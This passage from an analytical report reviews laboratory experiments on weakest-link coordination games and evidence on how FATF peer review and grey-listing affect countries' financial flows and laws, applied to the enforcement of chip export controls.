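Most of the damage comes from adding the third player. This is awkward for chip controls, which need far more than three countries.

Crawford explains the pattern by how people learn. Players expect the others to do roughly what they did last time, and adjust. In a large group, one low choice sets the result for everybody, so low effort earns more in that round and the others move towards it. When people play in changing pairs, a low choice hurts only one partner, and high effort can survive as long as most people choose it.

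Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. With a few minor exceptions, the groups of nine players settled within ten rounds at the median they started with. If the careful countries' efforts also count for something, as they probably do against chip smuggling, the starting level may matter more than it does when only the lowest effort counts. The comparison is imperfect because the two games also penalised players differently for departing from the group's median or minimum.

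The order of play matters as well. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested weakest-link goods alongside goods where efforts add up and goods where only the highest effort counts. The results strongly confirmed the theory for all three when players moved in turn, but players who moved at the same time only partly achieved the ideal outcome. This supports Varian's argument about acting in turn and suggests that governments might do better to commit publicly one after another than to promise action on the same day. However, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, read these early studies as showing good coordination only in groups of two.

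### How common the failure is

Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments in *When and Why?* in 2006, when many economists considered it settled that groups fail at such games. They concluded instead that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both inside and outside the laboratory, and that the early designs had made success unusually hard.

Experiments have found many changes that help groups do better. Groups improve when effort costs less, when success pays more, or when players can raise their effort in small steps (one experiment offered 101 levels instead of seven). Sending free messages such as "I intend to play 7" also helps. So does charging people to take part, perhaps because players who see that others have also paid have reason to expect that everyone means to succeed.

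Lengthening the game may be the most important of these changes. *Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run* describes an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart in which only one of six groups reached the best outcome when the game lasted ten rounds, but five of six did when it lasted longer.

The objection is strong when applied to governments, because they talk constantly and deal with one another for decades. But Weber points out that large groups still find coordination difficult when they can communicate, and Devetag and Ortmann accept that a survey of experiments can't establish how common the failure is in the world. If the objection is broadly right, countries that all want strict chip controls should eventually achieve them. Where enforcement stays weak for years, the likelier explanation is that some country can't afford it or doesn't want it, which more talking won't change.

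### Starting with two and adding members slowly

Weber proposed that large groups, such as firms and armies with thousands of people, come to coordinate by starting small. Each session of the experiment had 12 students. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the start for 12 rounds. In the other sessions, only two students played for the first five or six rounds. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew.

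In nine of these growing groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three others, the newcomers waited in another room and did not know what had happened in those rounds.

The lowest effort fell to 1 in all five control groups. It also fell to 1 in all three groups with uninformed newcomers by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, five kept the lowest effort at 3 or more for at least two rounds after reaching full size. Three of those five kept it at 7, a level no control group ever reached. In the other four, the lowest effort ended at 1 but stayed above 1 until the groups had at least nine members.

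This result is encouraging but not conclusive. If each session counts as one observation, as it probably should, the advantage over the control groups is only marginally significant. Most falls in the lowest effort (24 of 34) also came in a round when someone joined. In one session, players came to expect the lowest effort to drop by one with each new member, and some lowered their own effort in advance.

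How fast a group grows seems to matter too. In a follow-up, Weber let a participant decide how quickly to add members. All four who did this added members too fast, and effort fell. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest efforts were 6 and 7.

A peer review of chip controls could copy this by starting with a few diligent countries and showing each new member what the existing ones do. But the experiment does not show whether screening applicants helps, because nobody checked the newcomers' own records and the students could not turn anyone away. Slow growth also does not help a group that is already large and lax, as Weber acknowledges, and chips already pass through many countries.

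### Choosing whom to deal with

Riedl and colleagues tested what happens when players can refuse to interact with one another. Groups of 8 or 24 stayed together for 30 rounds, and everyone could look up what each member had done in earlier rounds. In the ordinary version, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the other version, each player chose an effort level and named the people they wanted to play with, and two players interacted only if each had named the other.

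A player's reward then depended on the lowest effort among their own partners. The experimenters multiplied it by the share of the group that the player dealt with, so in points a player earned

(number of partners ÷ number of other members) × (20 × lowest effort among self and partners − 10 × own effort + 60).

Because of the multiplier, excluding a player reduces what both sides can earn. Suppose that seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1. If they all deal with one another, the seven earn 10 points each and the low contributor earns 70. If the seven refuse to deal with the low contributor, each of them earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111, and the low contributor earns nothing. The seven do much better by refusing, but each would earn 130 if the eighth member also chose 7 and they let that player back in, so they have a reason to do so. In a group of 24, dropping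 one partner lowers each remaining member's earnings by only about 6 points, compared with 19 in the group of eight. This may be why the remedy did not weaken as groups grew.

In the ordinary version, groups of eight sometimes coordinated well and groups of 24 never did, and effort fell over time in both. When players could choose their partners freely, groups of both sizes quickly reached the best possible outcome, with everyone choosing 7 and dealing with everyone else. In the early rounds, high contributors excluded low ones, who responded by raising their effort until there were no low contributors left to exclude. The published article, *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2016), reports that players' earnings rose by about 50 per cent. The effect persisted when the experimenters changed what players could see and how the game paid them. It also appeared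 when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player, so exclusion may work partly as a signal rather than through lost income.

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021) look more closely at who excludes whom in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*. They put 108 people into groups of six to play 30 rounds of a simpler game, in which each person chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid more if both partners chose it. Both partners chose the risky option 72 per cent of the time when people could choose their partners and 33 per cent of the time when they could not.

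Players who chose the risky but better option dropped only 23 per cent of partners who had just played safe, and almost never dropped anyone else. When deciding whether to take back someone they had not dealt with in the previous round, they accepted 72 per cent of those who had just chosen the risky option and 15 per cent of those who had played safe. A fairly low rate of exclusion was enough because exclusion was predictable and easily reversed.

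Exclusion has the most impressive results of any remedy tried in experiments, but it depends on a feature that chip trading lacks. In the experiment, players who refuse to deal with a low contributor are completely protected, even if their partners still deal with that person. A country that stops shipping chips to a lax neighbour gets no such protection if another customer re-exports them there. In that case, exclusion works only if all the countries that still trade with one another refuse to trade with the lax one, or at least prevent re-exports to it. Governments have tried to cut off some countries' chip supplies, with consequences that no laboratory game reproduces.

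### Fines and disapproval

Members who can't avoid one another may still be able to punish low effort. Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012) tested this in *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* with 256 students in Jena, Germany, in 32 groups of eight. Every group first played eight ordinary rounds, and most fell to low effort, as expected. The experimenters wanted to know whether a group could recover from a bad history, which is a harder test than whether it could prevent one.

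For the next eight rounds, eight groups continued as before. In 12 groups, players saw everyone's effort after each round, without names, and could fine one another. Each fine cost the punished player 20 cents and the punisher 10. In the remaining 12 groups, players could send disapproval points, which cost nobody anything.

By the last round, the lowest effort had risen above its level at the end of the first half in 8 of the 12 groups with fines, 2 of the 12 with disapproval and none of the 8 unchanged groups. The lowest effort reached an average of 3.7 with fines and 2.6 with disapproval. In the first round after players could express disapproval, average effort jumped to 5.0, compared with 4.5 in the groups with fines, but it soon fell back once players learned that disapproval had no consequences.

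Fines did not help every group. Of the twelve groups that could use them, roughly a third reached the best outcome or came close, another third improved considerably, and four finished at the very bottom. With so few groups, the statistical evidence is not strong either. In the final round, the lowest effort was higher in groups with fines than in the unchanged groups, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The article that followed in 2023, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval's *Punishing the weakest link*, reports the same overall pattern, in which effort is low at first and rises substantially once players can impose sanctions.

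The weak effect of disapproval in the Jena experiment matters for peer review because a critical report with no consequences is a form of disapproval. An earlier experiment by Dugar, which Le Lec and colleagues discuss, found that free disapproval points raised effort. Two differences in design may explain the contrast. Dugar's players could express disapproval from the start, before low effort had become a habit, and everyone could see how many points each member received. In Jena, each player saw only their own total. Le Lec and colleagues give more weight to habit than to publicity, but no one has tested the two separately. If publicity made the difference, a published report could achieve more than the Jena result suggests.

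Fining also creates a free-rider problem. Every member gains when a low contributor reforms, but only the punisher pays the 10 cents, so each would rather leave it to someone else. The experimenters also hid the Jena players' identities and made retaliation impossible, whereas a government that penalises a trading partner can expect that partner to know who did it.

### Helping a poorer partner

All of these remedies assume that a low contributor could do more. Lei and colleagues tested the case where one side is too poor to do so, using 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair of students stayed together for 30 rounds and had a combined wealth of 10 units. The rich player had 6.25 units and the poor one 3.75 in the more equal pairs, compared with 8.25 and 1.75 in the less equal pairs.

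In each round, players first decided how much to give their partner. In some pairs, they could give only money, which the recipient could spend on anything. In others, they could give only in kind, adding directly to the recipient's share of the public good. In a third set, they could choose either. Each player then divided what was left between private consumption and their own share of the public good, and the smaller share set the level for both.

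The experimenters chose the numbers so that, in theory, the kind of aid would make no difference. Every pair should have reached a level of 3 with the right gift, which was 1 unit in the more equal pairs and 3 units in the less equal ones. The results, averaged over rounds 11 to 30, did not match the theory.

| | More equal pairs | Less equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best level without aid, in theory | 2 | 1 |
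| Money only | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| In-kind aid only | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Giver's choice | 2.36 | 2.89 |
| Level with the right gift, in theory | 3 | 3 |

In-kind aid worked better than money when wealth was very unequal, and worse when it was less so. Givers gave similar amounts in both forms, so the difference arose after the gifts were made. In the less equal pairs, poor players who received money spent more of it on their own consumption. In the more equal pairs, in-kind gifts often left one side of the public good with more than the other, and the excess was wasted. Lei and colleagues found that rich players who had the choice preferred to give in kind, even in the more equal pairs, where money worked better.

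Either kind of aid helped most in the less equal pairs, where the need was greatest, and more than doubled the level that the poor player could have supported alone. In the more equal pairs, in-kind aid raised that level by only a tenth. For chip controls, this supports sending inspectors and equipment to poor countries but gives little reason to send them to a prosperous trading hub.

In this game, however, players were meant to contribute an unrealistic two thirds of their wealth to the public good. The gifts were also unconditional, so the experiment does not test payments that depend on the recipient's effort.

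### Students, small stakes and no smugglers

Nearly all of these players were university students playing for little money. In the original experiment, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours. Dropping a partner or fining a low contributor cost a few cents, whereas a government that does something similar may lose a large export market or a military ally. Results also depend on who is playing. Le Lec and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups with a larger share of Danish participants did better. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment by Feri and others in which teams acting as single players coordinated better than individuals did, which is more hopeful for governments, since they also decide collectively.

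The players also shared a goal. In the minimum-effort game, everyone gains each time the whole group moves up a step, all the way to 7, so a low contributor is being cautious and doesn't oppose a higher level. Excluding or fining such a player changes what they expect from the others, which is often enough to raise their contribution. That change in expectations would not be enough to persuade a country that profits from re-exporting chips. Only the aid experiment made players unequal, and both still valued the public good in the same way.

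Effort was also easy to see. The experimenters truthfully announced the lowest effort after each round, and players who could exclude or fine others also saw what each member had done. No government has a comparable measure for its own chip controls, let alone another country's, because it cannot count the smugglers it misses.

Finally, these games, like most of the theory, leave out anyone trying to make the group fail. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* describes an experiment that includes such an opponent, a two-player game of attack and defence in which the failure of one component may be enough to disable a whole network. Smugglers also have a reason to hide which country is the weak point, so the record that governments would use to admit, exclude or punish one another could be false.

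## How FATF reviews and lists countries, and what a listing costs them

Students in the Jena experiment soon learned to ignore disapproval that cost them nothing, and a government might likewise ignore a critical review of its enforcement. FATF's supporters believe its reviews do cost countries money, because foreign banks cut back their business in the countries it publicly lists. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure that loss of business since at least 2009 and still disagree about whether it happens.

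### From evaluation to listing

The G7 countries and several others set up FATF in 1989, at first to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits. Its standard consists of 40 Recommendations, which now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. A country must, for example, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and run an office that analyses reports of suspicious transactions. Most countries outside FATF belong to one of nine regional bodies and have promised to meet the same standard.

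In a mutual evaluation, FATF's peer review of one country, experts from other countries rate the country's technical compliance and its effectiveness. For technical compliance, they assess whether its laws and institutions meet each FATF Recommendation, and rate it as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they assess results, and rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether courts confiscate their money. A country with excellent laws can still get low ratings for effectiveness if nobody enforces them.

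Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, describe the stages of an evaluation. Together with what can follow a bad one, the procedure runs like this:

1. At least six months before the assessors' visit, FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country, which then sends in its laws, statistics and other evidence.
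2. At least four months before the visit, the secretariat confirms the team. It usually consists of five experts from countries that have volunteered to help, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement.
3. The team spends about ten working days in the country.
4. At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the debate on the report. Outside reviewers and the country comment on the draft, and the team meets the country's officials to try to settle disagreements over ratings.
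5. The plenary, a meeting of FATF's members, debates the report and has the final say over its content.
6. If the ratings are bad enough, FATF refers the country to its International Co-operation Review Group. The country normally gets a year to fix the main problems.
7. If it doesn't fix enough of them, it agrees an action plan with deadlines, its government makes a high-level political commitment to carry out the plan, and the plenary puts it on the grey list.
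8. The country reports regularly on its progress. Once the plenary accepts that it has substantially completed the plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms are under way and likely to last. If they are, the plenary takes the country off the list.

In the fourth round of evaluations, a country's results were "bad enough" if, for example, it received one of the two lowest ratings on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or a low rating on six or more of the 11 outcomes.

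Monaco got through the last two steps fairly quickly. It joined the grey list in June 2024. By mid-October 2026, FATF had found its action plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Monaco came off the list at the end of that month, after 28 months. The median stay for countries that joined the lists between 2010 and 2020 was 3.5 years.

Governments make the final decision at every stage, so a country under review has months to lobby them. Banks also have months to learn that a bad report is coming, which makes the effect of the listing itself harder to measure.

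FATF lists only some of the countries that get bad evaluations. In October 2024 it changed its rules on which poorly rated countries it puts through active review. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial-sector assets. It generally leaves out countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, unless the plenary decides that one of them poses a significant risk, and it gives those countries longer to improve.

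On a strict weakest-link view, this change is a mistake, because launderers would move to whichever country FATF had left out. It makes sense if a tiny financial system can't absorb large sums without attracting attention, just as a small country can't order 50,000 chips unnoticed. The change also spares poor countries a reform programme that would occupy many of their few trained officials.

The fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, whereas evaluations used to come about once a decade. It puts more weight on effectiveness than earlier rounds. That may make good ratings harder to get, because a country can pass a law in months but needs years to secure convictions.

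### The lists at the end of 2026

FATF updates its lists in February, June and October. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, gives the year's changes to the grey list.

| Plenary in 2026 | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco |

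FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the June edition of the list, named 22 jurisdictions. FATF removed four in October, leaving 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. None of the four countries added in 2026 is on the United Nations' list of least developed countries, which fits the new criteria. In October, FATF warned Vietnam that it was reforming too slowly and that the plenary would consider next steps if Vietnam did not improve by the following meeting. None of the five countries named as diversion risks in the American chip rule of November 2026 is on the grey list.

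The black list did not change and still names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), a reposted notice from the US Treasury's financial crime office. FATF calls on all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which for North Korea include closing the branches of its banks. For Myanmar, FATF asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and their transactions.

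Finanssivalvonta, Finland's financial supervisor, says that FATF does not require enhanced checks on grey-listed countries and that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. FATF thus officially discourages the reaction from banks that supposedly makes the grey list effective.

National laws have sometimes gone further than FATF. British law, for example, used to require firms to make enhanced checks on customers established in grey-listed countries. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), this automatic requirement has applied only to black-listed countries since 30 June 2026, though firms must still make enhanced checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. All the studies of cost use data from before this change, so they may overstate what a listing costs today, at least in business with Britain.

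### Why a bank might pull back

The political scientist Julia Morse argued in 2019 that the lists work mainly through market enforcement, in which banks, investors or suppliers put pressure on a country by cutting back business with it, without any formal sanction. Banks leave without being ordered to, because staying has become more expensive or riskier for them.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes how a bank decides how carefully to check a customer. More careful checks cost more but reduce the risk of a fine, because regulators are more lenient with a bank that was paying attention. The bank chooses the amount of checking that minimizes the combined cost of checks and expected fines. When FATF lists the customer's country, the risk of a fine rises at every level of checking. The bank then checks more, its total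 cost rises, and some customers are no longer worth keeping.

The extra cost can be large compared with what a customer brings in. Foreign banks, for example, hold correspondent accounts at British banks to make international payments. One British bank estimated that enhanced checks on such an account add between £7,000 and £20,000 to a normal cost of no more than £2,400. If an account costs £2,400 and earns £5,000, the bank makes £2,600 without the enhanced checks and loses at least £4,400 with them. Small customers are therefore the first to lose their accounts, whether or not they have done anything suspicious.

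When one bank closes another's correspondent account, both banks' customers have to send payments through a longer chain of banks, which costs more and takes longer. Collin and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2015, a 1 per cent fall in the number of a country's correspondents typically came with a 0.82 per cent fall in the number of its cross-border payments and a 1.3 per cent fall in their value. Causation could run in either direction, since banks also close accounts that customers have stopped using.

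American fines for money laundering and related offences peaked at $15 billion in 2014. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion of that for violating sanctions on Iran. Market enforcement therefore relies on state power more than its name suggests. A bank's own regulator can punish it, though FATF cannot, and a bank that ignores FATF's warning about a country may find it harder to defend itself later.

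Lagarda and Verastegui give another reason the publication date should matter even if everyone expected the listing. Many banks use software that sorts countries into risk classes, and compliance staff typically update the classes only when FATF publishes its list. From then on, the software queues some payments involving the country for an employee to review by hand.

### Fewer payments received

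Collin and colleagues tested market enforcement using monthly counts of customer payments between each pair of countries from 2004 to mid-2014. The data came from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. Countries added to the grey list received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

Collin and colleagues had the advantage of monthly data, and they registered their hypotheses before doing the analysis, which makes it harder to go looking for a result. But they measured the number of payments, so if banks mostly dropped small customers, a 10 per cent fall might mean a much smaller fall in the value of payments. They found only limited evidence of an effect on trade or other flows.

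One of their results fits poorly with the theory that banks pull back because they fear strict regulators. If that were the reason, payments from strictly regulated countries should fall the most, but payments were more likely to fall when they came from countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks in those countries may worry more about losing their own correspondent banks, but that is only a guess.

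### A result that depended on missing data

Morse's own test used quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from banks in the main financial centres. The outcome was the logarithm of cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of how much money banks hold across borders. The estimated effect of listing was −0.157, a fall of about 14 per cent. By comparison, the median country's bank liabilities fell by about 10 per cent in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

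Two political scientists reran Morse's model in 2024 and found that the result depended on which countries were in it. The model had seven control variables, such as inflation and government debt, and it left out a country's data for any quarter in which the country lacked a figure for one of them. Poor countries often lack such figures. Of the 47 countries that FATF had listed, only ten remained in the model, alongside 39 that it had never listed.

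| Version of the model | Estimated effect of listing | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | −0.157 | 0.045 | 656 |
| Same observations, no control variables | −0.148 | 0.046 | 656 |
| All available countries, no control variables | −0.029 | 0.019 | 2,680 |
| Missing control variables filled in by estimation | 0.047 | 0.031 | 2,500 |

Dropping the control variables hardly changes the estimate, so they were not producing the effect. But restoring the missing countries shrinks the estimate by four fifths. On the larger sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. This rules out the 14 per cent fall that Morse reports, but not a smaller one.

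The reanalysis then accounted for countries joining the list in different years. A standard model compares newly listed countries partly with countries already on the list, which is misleading if the effect of listing builds up or fades over time. A newer method compares each year's newly listed countries with countries that FATF never listed. With data from 2000 to 2020, it showed no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

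The new estimates are very imprecise. For quarterly bank liabilities, the confidence interval runs from −0.434 to 0.235, or from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent, and Morse's original figure is well within it. Very few countries join the list in any one quarter, and the method also treats countries that leave the list as if they were still on it. The evidence against a large effect on bank liabilities therefore comes mostly from the simpler regression on the larger sample.

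De Koker, Howell and Morris reported in 2023 that listed countries receive less official foreign aid and less lending from bodies such as the World Bank. The 2024 reanalysis also found less World Bank aid when it estimated missing data, but the effect disappeared with the newer method.

### Quarterly flows and the date of listing

In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold instead used an algorithm to choose, from a long list, the control variables that best predicted capital flows. They estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, a figure that journalists and governments still quote. Lagarda and Verastegui built on this method with more data, and their estimates are much smaller.

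Their dataset covers 86 countries, 45 of which spent time on the grey list, mostly between 2005 and 2022. It combines data on payments between banks, available only for 2010 to 2017, with quarterly figures for capital flows and currency trading. They measured the effect of a listing in two main ways.

One is an average over the quarters just before and after a listing. A machine-learning model predicts a country's flows from economic conditions, and another predicts when the country will be close to a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui then test whether flows are lower than the first model predicts around listings that economic conditions don't explain.

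The other is a test for a sudden jump. They fit one line to the four quarters before the listing and another from the listing quarter onwards, then measure the gap between the lines at the date of publication. The same test at the date of removal shows how much is recovered. The results are percentages of quarterly GDP.

| | Average around listing | Jump at listing | Jump at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
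| Bank payments received | −1.75 | −1.25 | +0.76 |
| Capital inflows | −2.27 | −1.43 | +0.86 |
| Currency inflows | −0.94 (not significant) | −1.17 | About +0.8 (not always significant) |

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank and capital inflows fell by an average of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, a range that includes estimates using other control variables. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Outflows generally rose, but less reliably. They put the combined effect of both changes, converted to a yearly figure, at about 1 per cent of annual GDP.

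After a listing, capital inflows fell by 2.46 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries and by 1.16 per cent in advanced ones. They also fell more in countries that trade a lot (2.56 per cent) than in those that trade little (2.06 per cent). Open developing economies are therefore the most exposed to a listing, and rich trading hubs are less exposed.

Countries recovered between 40 and 70 per cent of the loss when they were removed from the list, depending on the type of flow. Banks can close a correspondent account quickly, but opening a new one takes time and money. Because part of the loss outlasts the listing, a country has a stronger reason to avoid being listed, but less to gain from completing its action plan once it is.

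Lagarda and Verastegui checked whether something else could have caused the jumps. Oil prices, American bond yields and a common measure of market fear did not jump on the same dates. They also gave countries false listing dates 500 times, chosen from the other dates on which FATF publishes its lists. The jumps measured at the false dates clustered around zero, and the real jumps were far outside that cluster. The fall in inflows also remained when they excluded countries that FATF had listed more than once.

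There are still reasons for caution about the estimated fall in bank payments. It is not statistically significant when the model allows only for permanent differences between countries and for shocks that hit all countries in the same quarter. It becomes significant after Lagarda and Verastegui add control variables, including American interest rates. This is puzzling, because those rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the allowance for common shocks should already cover them. One possible explanation is that the sample changed as they added other variables, as it did in Morse's model. However, they got similar though less precise results when they repeated the analysis on a common set of countries and years.

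Their results for money leaving through banks are also inconsistent. One table shows these outflows falling by 0.67 per cent of quarterly GDP when a country is listed, and another shows them rising by about 0.6 per cent. Neither figure is statistically significant. The findings on inflows are more reliable.

The data cover only the formal financial system. If a business can no longer receive a bank transfer, it may turn to a money transfer shop or a cryptocurrency. The country's actual loss is then smaller than the measured loss, but more of its money moves where regulators can't see it. Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that listing reduces money laundering.

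### Why the studies disagree

The studies cover different countries and periods. Kudrle's 2009 study, which found little effect, covered 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. Collin and colleagues point out that this was before regulators began imposing very large fines, so banks had less reason to pay attention to the lists. Most of the countries that FATF had listed dropped out of Morse's model, including many of the poorest.

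Annual data can hide a short dip in capital inflows. Balakina and colleagues, who found no consistent effect in 2017, used yearly figures for 126 countries. If a listing reduced inflows by 2 per cent of quarterly GDP for two quarters and they then recovered, the loss would be only 1 per cent of annual GDP, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations in capital flows.

Banks can also react before the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank payments received fell by 1.25 per cent of quarterly GDP when they dated the event from the formal listing, and by 1.55 per cent when they dated it from the first public announcement. A study that treats the months just before a listing as normal will therefore understate the total cost. But part of that cost may come from the bad evaluation itself, which might have lost the country business even if FATF had published no list.

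FATF lists countries with weak controls, and these countries may also have corruption or political trouble that would drive investors away anyway. That would make a listing look more costly than it is. On the other hand, the countries with the most to lose may reform in time to avoid the list, leaving on it the countries that a listing hurts least.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Bank liabilities build up over years, so they may barely change when inflows slow for a few months. Payment counts change immediately, but they give a $50 remittance the same weight as a $50 million loan.

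Overall, the evidence favours a modest fall in the money and payments that reach a listed country through banks. Collin and colleagues agree with Lagarda and Verastegui on this, but the two studies are not independent, because both used records of interbank payment messages from overlapping years. A loss of 14 per cent of bank liabilities or 7.6 per cent of GDP is not a safe assumption. It is unclear how long the loss usually lasts, because most of the precise estimates cover only a few quarters before and after the listing.

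### The rational myth

The political scientists who reran Morse's model think a listing may have no systematic financial cost. To explain why, they looked at how banks make decisions, conducting seven interviews with specialists in money laundering controls and companies that supply banks with information about customers.

Banks reportedly have far too many lists for any single one to matter much. The European Union, for example, has its own, which only partly overlaps with FATF's. According to the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*, the Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries outside the EU. One compliance officer described a 35-page index with twelve screening lists on each page, or about 420 in all. Large banks also buy detailed files on individual customers, which are far more specific than a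 warning about a whole country.

Other evidence is consistent with this. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes a questionnaire that banks use to assess one another. Nine of its 107 questions refer to FATF, but none is about business with countries on FATF's lists. In a field experiment, researchers posing as customers asked for services that would break FATF's rules, and mentioning FATF made no significant difference to the replies.

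Seven interviews are not many, and a company that sells files on individual customers has a commercial reason to call country lists crude. FATF's assessments also feed into the country risk ratings that such companies sell, so a bank may act on those assessments without consulting the list. The rival explanation, that software reacts on the day of publication, fits the jumps that Lagarda and Verastegui measured, but we can't tell from them what happened inside any bank.

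Governments work hard to avoid being listed, which is odd if a listing costs little. One official compared the prospect to "a gun to the head". The political scientists explain this as a rational myth, a term that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced in 1977. An organisation adopts a procedure that looks technical and objective, others assume that it works, and hardly anyone checks. FATF's nearly 200-page handbook, trained assessors and regular calendar make the threat look real. Governments reform to avoid the loss they expect, and each reform convinces others that the loss must be serious. OPEC may benefit from a similar belief, since governments treat it as able to set the world oil price despite evidence that it cannot.

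The countries that avoid the list pose a problem for this argument. Suppose that ten countries have weak controls and that a listing would badly hurt only five of them. If those five reform in time, FATF lists only the other five, and researchers find that listing does no harm, even though the threat of it made five countries reform. The political scientists reply that banks, not governments, decide how much money to withdraw. That doesn't solve the problem, because how much a country loses also depends on how much it relies on foreign banks, and governments know this when they decide whether to reform.

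Even if the losses from listing are a myth, the threat of them could still change behaviour, because a government acts on the loss it expects. In the earlier example with b = 10, 2 and 2, a reluctant country gains 3.56 by dropping back to its preferred level of effort. A certain penalty of 4 would stop it, but so would a 20 per cent chance of losing 20, or a mistaken belief in that chance. While governments believe the threat, it can work without anyone suffering a loss. It weakens once they see their neighbours go on the list and lose nothing, and a new review body would begin without the reputation that FATF has built since 1989.

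## What listing and peer review change in national law and enforcement

Governments try hard to stay off FATF's lists, regardless of how much a listing would actually harm them. They can pass laws, enforce them or reduce the crime itself, but progress on one may not lead to progress on the next. For example, police can catch more money launderers without reducing the amount of laundering.

### New laws

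In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF began publishing its lists in roughly their present form in 2010. Morse (2019) concludes in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that the lists significantly increased the number of countries with such laws.

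The evidence comes from comparing how long listed and unlisted countries took to act. In a talk about the book that followed, Morse reported that after five years almost all listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted ones. Morse also described listed countries as eight times more likely to adopt one. This makes sense as a monthly rate, but not as the chance of having a law after five years, since eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still have no law after five years, then at eight times the monthly rate 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent, would have none. About 90 per cent would therefore have passed one, which is close to what Morse reported.

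In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed already had strong laws, while none of the countries it later listed did. FATF chose countries partly because their laws were weak, so the listed countries had more to fix. Where a country's action plan calls for a law, the country must also pass one to leave the list, so the figure of almost 100 per cent partly reflects this requirement. Still, governments could have refused and stayed on the list, and hardly any did. Some unlisted countries with far more capable governments, such as Germany and Brazil, took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

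An earlier and harsher list had produced concessions even faster. *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi 2021) describes how FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions in 2000 and blacklisted 15 of them that June. FATF had told its members to prepare countermeasures, from warning banks to imposing full economic sanctions. The four biggest offshore financial centres on the list (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama) quickly met all of FATF's demands. Seven more jurisdictions made significant concessions, another three did enough to avoid sanctions, and only Nauru moved too slowly.

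Countries sometimes change their laws before they are listed. South Africa entered a year of observation after a 2021 evaluation rated it non-compliant on five of FATF's 40 Recommendations. In December 2022 it passed a broad amendment to its laws on money laundering and terrorist financing (Maslen 2023, *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*). FATF still listed it two months later. A study that counts only reforms made after a listing would miss this amendment.

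By June 2023 FATF had publicly identified 98 jurisdictions as needing reform, and 72 of them had made the changes it wanted. According to Nershi, 96 per cent of states were compliant or largely compliant with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. By these measures, few weak links remain on paper.

### More cases, mostly while the assessors are watching

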